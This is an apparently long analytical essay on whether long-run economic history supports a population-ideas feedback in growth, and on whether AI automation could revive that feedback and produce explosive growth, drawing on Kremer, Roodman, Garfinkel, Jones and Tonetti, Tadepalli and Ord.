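Random errors in historical population estimates can make the feedback look weaker than it is. Suppose 200 million people were alive at both the beginning and the end of a century, but the record shows only 180 million at the beginning. Population then seems to have grown by 11% from a low starting point. Errors of this kind make small populations look fast-growing, which lowers the measured slope of growth rate against population. Kremer adds that the errors in prehistoric growth rates are tiny in absolute terms, because growth itself was tiny. A rate of 0.3% a year over ten thousand years would have multiplied population by more than ten trillion, so average growth must have been far lower than in modern times.

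The argument about random errors fails if the people who compiled the figures had a theory in mind. Guinnane objects that most of the series comes from an atlas whose authors often inferred population from their view of the economy, and that their rounding produced errors that are not random in the way the argument requires. Kremer had considered the possibility of a hidden theory and thought it would not weaken the evidence. The atlas's authors seem to have assumed that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off, which is not what the feedback predicts. If they filled gaps by assuming constant growth, that would also count against the feedback.

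This defence works within each era, but less well across eras. An author who believes that farming and then industry transformed the world will tend to estimate slow growth before each change and faster growth after it. A regression over the whole period would then show acceleration that comes partly from the author's belief.

The problem is worst for the oldest numbers. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) concludes that the estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades before Kremer's article.

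The apparent acceleration in population growth after AD 1 depends on the population estimate for that year. If there were 170 million people, population grew by 0.037% a year over the previous ten thousand years and by 0.061% a year over the next fifteen centuries. If the true figure was 50% larger, the rates are 0.042% and 0.034%, and the acceleration disappears. An error that large is quite possible, since a population database used by climate researchers puts the uncertainty for AD 1 at 75% in either direction.

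Agreement between data sets is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because they share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for a book on the long-term future, points out that the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on the same atlas for all his estimates before 1500. Roodman found that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, and attributed this to authors copying and adjusting earlier figures.

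### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960, long before Kremer's work, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an accelerating curve fitted to about two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date Kremer presumes they meant as a joke. When that date passed, the world's population was a little over 8 billion.

The curve had failed much earlier. World population growth peaked in 1963, three years after the article appeared, and has slowed since. The curve had fit two thousand years of data well until shortly before then, which is a reason to distrust any forecast that only extends a curve.

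Population growth has stopped accelerating, but this does not refute the feedback for earlier centuries. In Kremer's full model, growth also stops accelerating once incomes are high enough for families to become smaller. However, the model does not specify when this happens, and Kremer took the fall in births from existing evidence, so the actual slowdown is not evidence for the model. The feedback has to be tested on data from before births fell, or on a quantity that smaller families need not slow down.

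### Random growth

Roodman used such a quantity, gross world product, which is the output of the whole world economy. The paper dates from 2020 and appeared as a preprint in May 2026. Its data end in 2019. With Y for gross world product, the equation is roughly

growth rate of Y = sY^B − d + random shocks

The constant s sets the overall pace, and d is a steady loss, such as the forgetting of knowledge. B is the scale effect, which plays the same role as the exponent on N in Kremer's model.

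The main novelty in Roodman's equation is how it handles shocks. In Kremer's regressions, each period has its own error, and the next period starts afresh from the recorded population. In Roodman's equation, a shock immediately changes the size of the economy, which changes how fast it grows afterwards, so a run of negative shocks can delay all later growth. The equation therefore gives a range of possible histories from any starting point. Roodman also assumes that shocks get larger in percentage terms as the economy grows, partly because this makes the equation solvable.

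The output series is the product of population and income per person. The population figures come from Kremer's sources. For income, Roodman used Maddison's estimates from AD 1 and assumed $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier. Roodman filled gaps in the income figures before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population. As a result, the series shows income falling slightly across the Black Death, when incomes in Europe rose. For the period before about 1500, Roodman therefore used largely the same evidence as Kremer, but analysed it with a better method.

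Roodman mildly prefers the version that starts in 10,000 BC and uses one observation per decade after 1950. It estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Starting from the size of the economy in 2019, the model's output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. Changing the early figures to the edges of their assumed uncertainty moves B only to 0.49 or 0.62, and the median year to 2050 or 2043. Using yearly data after 1950 lowers B to 0.43.

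The starting date matters more for whether a takeoff happens at all. When the equation is fitted to data from 1,000,000 BC onward and run forward from that date, 98% of simulated histories never take off. When both the data and the run start in 10,000 BC, practically all of them do, but at vastly different times. According to Garfinkel, roughly a quarter take off before AD 1. So even if the feedback was real and strong, it did not determine the date of the Industrial Revolution to within a few centuries.

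Most observations since 10,000 BC fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the range that the equation predicts for them. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher in its predicted range, and each observation since 1960 has been lower in its range than the one before. Roodman takes these runs as a sign that the model leaves something out, because random shocks should not keep moving successive observations in the same direction.

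Recent growth has been much slower than the model predicts. A curve with a scale effect of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies that the economy was already growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. It had grown at 3.7% a year since 2000, doubling in size. The median year of 2047 therefore depends on the economy first returning to a trend that it has been falling behind for sixty years.

The same equation, fitted to population alone, gives a scale effect about half as large as the 1.03 in one of Kremer's regressions, and a median year of 2175. Part of the difference arises because the newer data include the fall in births. An exponent of around a half is close to the 0.58 that Jones's parameter values imply, so it too leaves much of the acceleration unexplained by population.

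The equation fails for income per person. When it is fitted to average world income or to income in France, it produces a typical history in which income becomes infinite before 6600 BC. An equation with a single variable cannot keep income flat for thousands of years and then let it rise, so the growth models need two, technology and population. The long record of total output supports the idea that growth accelerated, but it is not a test of this two-variable mechanism.

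### Proportional growth, or any acceleration at all?

Garfinkel tested the claim that, from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy, and found very little empirical support for it. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

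Garfinkel fitted an exponent like B to the population data from 10,000 BC onwards, adding one later observation at a time. Until the data reached about 1750, the exponent was not significantly above 0, though it was significantly below 1. When Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, the exponent was above 0 for most of the record, mainly because of the period between 10,000 and 5000 BC. The main evidence for acceleration before the Industrial Revolution therefore depended on the choice of weights and on the estimates for those two dates, which are among the most doubtful in the series.

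Roodman replied that a test of exact proportionality asks for too much, since growth accelerates with any exponent above zero. Garfinkel accepted this.

To extend a trend into the future, it makes sense to use all the data, and then the exponent B is clearly above zero. But using data from the Industrial Revolution to explain the Industrial Revolution comes close to assuming the answer, since every theory agrees that growth rose then. The feedback theory differs from the others in predicting that growth had already been rising for thousands of years, and the evidence on that is compatible with a B of either 0.5 or 0.

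Garfinkel also doubts that ideas drove much of the early growth. In China between AD 200 and 1800, for instance, much of the growth came from new crops, reclaimed land and larger markets. Part of this objection depends on what counts as an idea. Any number of farmers can learn to grow a faster-ripening rice, so it belongs in A. But draining a marsh adds land, which the models hold constant.

### Growth in steps

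The main rival description is that growth rose in a few jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treated world output as the sum of several parts, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing part starts out tiny, so it can exist for a long time with little effect on the total. Once it becomes the largest part, the whole economy grows at about its rate, so total growth accelerates even though each part's growth rate stays the same.

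| Part | Doubling time (years) | Largest part from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BC |
| (no clear interpretation) | 58 | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 |

The sum of the four parts fits the data with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola has an error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. But the comparison favours the sum because it has eight adjustable numbers (a size and a growth rate for each part), while a hyperbola has about three.

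Hanson also could not link the third part to any real change in the economy, and says it seems to be there only to make the move from farming to industry gradual enough. A second version drops that part and lets the speed of each changeover vary. It fits the data slightly better, but it gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, and industry overtakes farming only in 2020. Growth should therefore have been speeding up in the early twenty-first century, but output took 19 years to double.

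Commenting on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the population figures between AD 1 and 1500 are too noisy to show much. He argued that without them, other considerations favour continuous acceleration over a single jump from one constant growth rate to another. Continuous acceleration needs fewer assumptions, he said, and growth clearly kept rising after 1500, where the data are better.

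Garfinkel leans the other way because farming and industrial economies seem too different for one equation to describe both. Before coal, for example, nearly all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which loosely limited output per person. Removing such a limit could start fast growth without a long build-up. Garfinkel presents this as a judgement, not a finding from the growth data, and thinks we know little about growth before modern times.

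Archaeologists can roughly estimate past populations without the atlas by counting the radiocarbon-dated remains from each century. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* reports that human populations grew by about 0.04% a year for most of the last 12,000 years, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers living at the same time.

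The radiocarbon estimate agrees with the average in Kremer's data, which is 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1. But growth in those data rises about thirtyfold within that period, from 0.0045% to 0.14%, whereas the radiocarbon result points to one long-term rate. The result also conflicts with Hanson's account, in which the hunting economy grows at 0.0003% a year, less than a hundredth of the rate of the foragers in the radiocarbon record. The radiocarbon method has a weakness, since people who settle down or change their tools also leave different remains. Still, the result casts doubt on both accounts for the period for which supporting evidence is most needed.

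### What English wages add

England has better records, which allow a test that doesn't depend on world totals. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate productivity there by assuming that a larger population lowers wages by a predictable amount. If wages are higher than that relationship implies, productivity must have improved.

Their estimate of zero productivity growth before 1600 isn't precise enough to be evidence against a slow build-up. With a land share of one third, Kremer's data imply growth of only about 0.2% a decade from 1200 to 1500, which lies within the estimate's range of uncertainty.

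The rise in England's productivity growth after 1600 is harder to explain by the feedback. Growth rose to about 2% a decade, roughly ten times what Kremer's data imply for the Middle Ages. World population between 1600 and 1800 was on average less than twice its size between 1200 and 1500, so under Kremer's simple rule the growth rate of technology should have less than doubled. England is one country and may have been catching up with ideas from elsewhere, but Bouscasse and colleagues look for causes closer to 1600, such as the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing and the spread of literacy, and the expansion of trade.

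The second acceleration, to 5% a decade after 1810, is closer to what a growing population would produce. But Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the rise in total output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land. Steam engines burned coal, so energy no longer had to come from fields and forests. If the land share falls from one third to one sixth, population in Kremer's model can grow twice as fast with no increase in the flow of ideas. The falling land share may therefore explain part of the modern acceleration in population, which strongly influences Kremer's regressions.

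Those regressions use population growth as a stand-in for the growth of technology, which works only if population soon rises to the level that technology can support. But population in England responded slowly to income. Half the effect of a plague took at least a century to fade, and one earlier study cited by Bouscasse and colleagues estimated 431 years. Population growth in any one century may therefore reflect recovery from an old disaster more than new ideas. The delay hardly matters over several thousand years, but the population figures for periods that long are mostly guesses.

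## Whether the same equations predict a takeoff driven by AI

Doubts about the early record matter less for the future, because the feedback between population and ideas has stopped. It depended on extra output leading to extra people, which ended when families in rich countries became smaller. AI could restore the feedback in another form, since an economy can turn output into chips and robots, which could do the work that extra people would have done.

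### Why the old loop stopped

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) dates the end of the feedback between population and ideas to about 1880, when richer people began to have fewer children. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown by about 2% a year, with no sign of speeding up.

The idea production function gives that result. Before the transition, new ideas supported more people and so more researchers. Afterwards the number of researchers grew only at a steady percentage rate, which produces steady growth in ideas when φ is below 1. If population growth keeps slowing, research will probably expand more slowly too. Davidson therefore considers stagnation highly plausible, as well as explosive growth.

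The date of 1880 fits the rich countries better than the world. The world population's growth rate kept rising until 1963, so if ideas crossed borders freely, the loop should have kept accelerating for another eighty years. The earlier date could reasonably be explained by most research taking place in the few countries where families were already shrinking, but then the relevant population was theirs, and Kremer's evidence comes from the world total.

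### Machines in place of people

Suppose machines could do everything that workers and researchers do. K is the stock of these machines, meaning chips that run AI and robots for physical work. The rule for output becomes

Y = A K^(1−κ)

where κ (kappa) is the share of whatever stays fixed, such as land, energy or tasks that only people can do. The fixed inputs drop out of sight, as land did before. (In Hansen and Prescott's farm rule, κ was the exponent on capital.)

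People build the machines from output. If they put a fraction s of output into new machines each year, and a fraction d of the old ones wears out, then

growth rate of K = s × (A / K^κ) − d

The term in brackets is output per machine, and it behaves as income per person does in a Malthusian economy. Ideas raise it and crowding lowers it. With A constant, machines multiply until their output only just pays for replacing the ones that wear out. A given A therefore supports this many machines:

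K = (sA / d)^(1/κ)

Now let the machines look for ideas:

growth rate of A = δK^λ / A^(1−φ)

Replacing K with the number that A supports makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ/κ − (1−φ)). Growth accelerates if that exponent is above zero, which means

λ > κ(1−φ)

This is the old feedback condition with κ in place of the land share.

The derivation takes a shortcut by letting the stock of machines adjust at once. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, published a proof that the condition still holds when machines accumulate gradually. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote the proof in December 2025, after Philip Trammell had found a mistake in the one that Jones and two colleagues published in 2019. It follows K^κ and A^(1−φ) instead of K and A, which removes the drag that each quantity exerts on its own growth. What is left is a loop gain:

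λ / [κ(1−φ)]

If the gain is above 1, machines and ideas both become infinite at a finite date. If it is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant percentage rate. If it is below 1, each round of feedback adds less than the one before. Wear and tear does not change this threshold, because when the gain is above 1, the feedback eventually outgrows any fixed rate of loss.

The proof also covers the case where machines do only part of the research, which makes their exponent in the idea production function smaller than λ. If machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and φ is 1/2, the gain is 2.

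The American research data behind Roodman's φ of −2.1 make 1−φ equal to 3.1. With λ at 1, the outcome then depends on κ.

| Fixed share κ | κ(1−φ) | Loop gain | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 1/3 | 1.03 | 0.97 | No, narrowly |
| 0.6 | 1.86 | 0.54 | No |

Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that workers receive around two thirds of American output. As long as people do their present jobs and their number is fixed, κ is therefore at least 0.6, and the condition fails. If machines took over half of what people do, κ would fall to about a third, almost exactly the dividing line. These figures favor a takeoff, since the table assumes that machines already do all the research.

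Whether the condition holds also depends on which work machines take over. If they did all the production and nothing else were scarce, κ would be near zero and growth would accelerate no matter how hard ideas were to find. If they did all the research but none of the production, κ would be 1 and the condition would become λ > 1−φ, which fails by a wide margin with 1−φ at 3.1. In a review of models of full automation, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically in a wide range of models, while automating research would speed up the change but might not bring it about alone.

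Even a feedback loop that accelerates may start slowly. When κ is zero, the stock of machines grows at the rate sA − d, where s is the share of output invested, A is the yearly output per dollar of capital, and d is the depreciation rate. Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that capital is worth 2.5 years of output. A dollar of capital then produces 40 cents a year, and the stock grows by 3% a year. Growth of 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, would require each dollar of capital to produce $1.75 a year, or people to invest a much larger share of output.

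### The case from history

Davidson gave three arguments that AI could push growth in gross world product above 30% a year by 2100. The first is that the feedback between population and ideas made growth accelerate until the demographic transition broke the loop, so a new loop through AI should make it accelerate again. The second is that most models built to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. The third, which uses no model, is that growth has risen a great deal over history for reasons economists do not fully understand, and 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another rise.

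Davidson's historical argument is open to all the objections to the early data. In the series that Roodman used, growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, and extending that pattern gives 30% within a few decades. (Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047.) Anyone who shares Garfinkel's distrust of the figures before 1500 has to drop the first two dates, which leaves too little data to extrapolate from.

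The argument from modern growth models depends on whether machines can replace people in nearly everything, and therefore on κ. It does not require ancient population figures.

All the economists surveyed about growth to 2100 thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. But they saw growth data only from 1900 onwards, received no information about AI and were not asked about outcomes they thought less than 10% likely. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was "plausible but far from certain".

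### The tasks that machines cannot do

Most of the disagreement since 2021 has been about the tasks that people still have to do. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that an ordinary desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s. American growth nevertheless stayed near 2% a year. Computers did some tasks far better, but people still had to do the rest.

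Economists call such tasks weak links. (Kremer published a theory of them in 1993, the same year as the population model.) How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. (The original papers write σ.) When ε is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti work out what happens if machines do a group of tasks infinitely well and everything else stays the same:

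new output / old output = [1 / (1 − share)]^(ε/(1−ε))

The share is what the economy now spends on those tasks. The table gives the rise in output for two cases.

| Tasks done infinitely well | Share of output | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything software does now | 2% | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | One third | 14% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an ε of 0.3, at which perfect automation of all cognitive work would produce a one-time increase in output of less than a fifth.

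The derivation above treats κ as a constant, which is right only if ε is 1. With weak links, ε is lower and spending shifts towards whatever is scarce, so κ rises towards 1 as machines become abundant. A fixed input that takes 10% of spending today could take most of it later, and then a condition that holds now would fail. Automation lowers κ, because each task that machines take over leaves fewer for people. Whether growth accelerates depends on which of these two effects is faster.

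In Jones and Tonetti's full model, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output goes toward both building machines and paying for research. They set λ to 1 and φ to −2, so each 1% rise in output raises ideas by a third of 1% in the long run. The loop gain is therefore one third of the effect of ideas on income per person.

In one run of the model, machines everywhere keep improving as they have in American private business since 1950. A 1% rise in ideas then raises income per person by about 2.85%, so the gain is 0.95. In the other run, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, and the gain is 2.06.

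| | Business as before | Everything like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Loop gain | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start (% a year) | 2 | 4.2 |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Eventual result | 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |

Those results hold when people always do some tasks but their share shrinks towards zero. If people keep doing 3% of tasks forever, growth in both versions eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines can do everything, both versions explode. In the business version the three futures look alike for 75 years, so economic data from the next few decades might not show which one is under way.

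In the computer version, growth explodes even though the share of income going to machines stays near 36%. The remaining share, about 64%, goes to people, which would put κ at 0.64. With 1−φ at 3, the simple condition for explosive growth would then not be met. That condition misses the explosion because it assumes that 1% more ideas raises output by only 1% at given inputs, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model 1% more ideas makes machines several per cent better and also changes which tasks they do.

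The business version is very close to the dividing line. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, an automation rate of 1.8% a year instead of 1.7% would raise the gain above 1. They got the 1.7% figure by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in past years, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate were half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The long delay before growth speeds up is easier to trust than the finding that the business version falls just below the line.

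Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated before growth accelerates. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but not the timing. It cites 13% growth by 2040 as the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's work and expects at least 30%, mainly because it expects AI to automate tasks sooner than they assume.

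### A loop inside the AI industry

AI companies can also get more AI workers without adding chips, because better software lets the same chips run more copies of a model. Those copies can then improve the software further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it and is on track to do most of their research and development within a few years.

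If C is the quantity of chips and A the efficiency of the software, the number of AI researchers is C × A. With C constant,

growth rate of A = δC^λ × A^(λ − (1−φ))

For a software loop by itself, κ equals 1, which means that it gets no help from building machines, and the general condition for accelerating growth becomes λ > 1−φ. For the American economy as a whole, λ/(1−φ) is about 0.3, far below the required 1. But φ differs between fields, and software seems to be one of the easier ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects published estimates of the ratio, which run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. All the central values except the one for chess are above 1, but three of the five ranges extend below it.

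Including other feedback loops makes the condition easier to meet. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates, by judgement rather than calculation, the chance that each loop would sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for the software loop by itself, 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips, and 80% for one in which AI helps produce more of them.

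Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled the links between fields. Discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's fastest version takes about forty years, but both teams agree that the speed of automation is crucial.

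Chips raise a further difficulty, because researchers need them for experiments as well as for running AI workers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the outcome depends on whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can, a software explosion looks at least possible. If it can't, a fixed number of chips limits the amount of useful research, and progress can accelerate without limit only if φ is above 1, in which case human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. Kremer used twentieth-century growth to argue that φ cannot be that high for technology as a whole, so a software explosion is very unlikely if the number of chips is fixed and labour can't replace experiments.

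### Two requirements for AI research

The idea production function includes the number of researchers but not their ability. With any λ above zero, enough first-year students could outdo the most gifted scientist. That may be harmless when R is the population of a continent, since a larger population contains more gifted people, but it is a serious problem when R is the number of copies of one AI model, since they all fail at the same tasks.

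Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all (capability) from the amount of work that each chip does on those tasks (efficiency). Tasks are complements, and both chips and human researchers are fixed in number. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks left to humans by μ%. A software explosion then requires both

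λη > 1−φ

and

λμ > (1−ε)(1−φ)

If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves fast enough, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and total research no longer grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Efficiency gains play the role in this model that population growth played in the historical ones.

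Tadepalli estimated how AI efficiency responds to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The chips needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Averaging this with slower estimates from model training gives 2.5. Staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The resulting return is 1.07, above the 1 needed for a takeoff, and means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient.

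Tadepalli measured capability by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Since 2023 it had doubled about every 131 days. If work is spread over longer tasks in the same way as over METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that remains for humans. Tadepalli attributed 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing power. These figures give a return on capability of 3.45, well above 1.

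Both inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from their plausible ranges. Both requirements held in 49% of the combinations. In another 37%, capability was sufficient but efficiency was not. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the chosen ranges. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

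The result also depends on counting only human staff as research input. If AI already writes most of the code, research input has probably grown faster than the number of employees. If it grew 2.6-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, the return on efficiency would fall below 1. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips used for experiments, which increased too.

METR's test covers fairly routine computer work, and Ord points out that a model could do well on it and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. If original research is a separate kind of task, rather than just a longer one, Tadepalli's estimate of capability is too high.

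Tadepalli also holds the number of chips fixed, but growth in that number would matter even without an accelerating feedback loop. Under the rule from Kremer's model, technology grows λ/(1−φ) times as fast as a steadily growing research force. If AI could do all research and the number of AI researchers doubled every year, technology would eventually improve by about 25% a year, even with λ at 1 and 1−φ at 3.1. This could last only while the economy could afford the extra chips each year.

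### How long each round takes

A feedback loop that runs through machines could be much quicker than one that depends on raising children. But growth can reach infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth, only if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero. The growth models treat the feedback as instantaneous, so any acceleration in them is singular.

Ord proves that growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the rounds also shrink fast enough for the lengths of all future rounds to add up to a finite time. The gains must also add up to an unlimited total. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years, and even a fixed gain per round is enough. But if the rounds take a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, so no gain per round, however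 large, leads to infinity at a finite date.

An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the finest chips takes decades. Ord thinks a loop made only of the quick steps would soon run out of improvements, and that each slower step takes some minimum time.

If so, growth would speed up while AI shortened the rounds, then continue at a high but constant percentage rate, and finally level off. The feedback condition still predicts whether growth speeds up at first. It cannot give a date for infinite output, so the equations in Jones and Tonetti's computer version, which give 2060, must stop applying by then.

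Ord points out that a quantity with monthly gains of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on, stays finite forever, even though its growth would look like the start of a singular explosion. Some measures could also reach infinity without much happening. For example, an infinite time horizon on METR's test would only mean that a model never failed at that kind of task. Ord suggests that companies report how long their rounds take, since that would be more informative than the growth figures.

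### Land, energy and other limits

Nothing physical can grow forever. Ord lists several limits that AI might reach, including the best possible chip, the best possible neural network and a lack of data on subjects that people rarely write about. Progress could stall at any of these, perhaps well short of the physical limits.

Even a short period of explosive growth would transform the economy. At 30% a year, output would be about 14 times as large after ten years and 2,600 times as large after thirty. It therefore matters most whether limits apply before output has grown 14-fold or only later. Energy and land enter the model through κ, and if nothing can replace them, their share rises as everything else becomes plentiful. A small share today is therefore only weak evidence that they would not slow growth early on.

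The condition already accounts for the objection that ideas get harder to find, through the term 1−φ. Jones and Tonetti used a φ of −2 and still got an explosion in their computer version. The objection holds for a loop in which people still do most of the work, but not for one in which machines do nearly all of it. It would be stronger if φ itself fell as knowledge accumulated, but none of these models allows that.

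### What the historical models imply with AI added

Kremer's model predicts the most explosive takeoff. Its values, λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5, meet the condition at any κ up to 1, so machines that did only research would be enough. Those values probably overstate the feedback, however. People became richer in Kremer's model because births could not keep up with ideas. Machines have no biological limit on their numbers, so output per machine could stay close to the replacement level while total output grew rapidly. People would gain if they owned the machines. Trammell and Korinek find that labour's share of income would fall sharply, while wages could rise or fall.

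With Jones's original values, λ = 3/4 and φ = 1/2, the condition also holds at any κ. In the same model without AI, growth in income per person fades to zero once population stops growing, so adding AI changes the outcome from stagnation to explosive growth. The innovation share, π, would become the fraction of machines that look for ideas. It would affect when growth accelerates, as it does in the historical simulation, but not whether it accelerates. Jones has since changed φ from 1/2 to −2, and at that value the old model produces explosive growth only if κ is below 1/4.

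In Galor and Weil's model, parents have fewer children because education raises a child's earnings. If AI did all the skilled work and schooling no longer raised earnings, parents would again choose no schooling for their children. They could then raise more children in the same time, as long as they had some other income. This would reverse the demographic transition, although the model leaves out most of the other reasons for small families.

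Lagerlöf's version cannot show what AI would do to growth. It caps the effect of population on progress, so above a certain population size, extra AI researchers would add nothing. Without the cap, progress is proportional to the number of people, which corresponds to λ = 1 and φ = 1, and a feedback loop through machines would make growth explode at any κ.

Hansen and Prescott's model has no feedback between population and ideas. Factory productivity improves at a constant rate whether people or AI do the research, and factories always need labour, so the model predicts steady growth forever. That prediction is weak evidence against an AI takeoff, because Hansen and Prescott assumed the growth rate rather than explaining it.

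One could add a third technology that needs only machines, with output equal to Aᵣ × K. Under their adoption rule, firms would start using it once a machine produced more than it cost to rent. The stock of machines would then grow at the rate sAᵣ − d, which would rise as Aᵣ improved. Growth would keep accelerating even though machines did no research, but it would not become infinite at any finite date.

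The acceleration could be very slow. Suppose growth starts at 3% a year, and investment and depreciation match Jones and Tonetti's figures. If Aᵣ improved by about 1.2% a year, as factory technology does in Hansen and Prescott's model, growth would take about 124 years to reach 30% a year. It would take about 15 years if Aᵣ improved by 10% a year.
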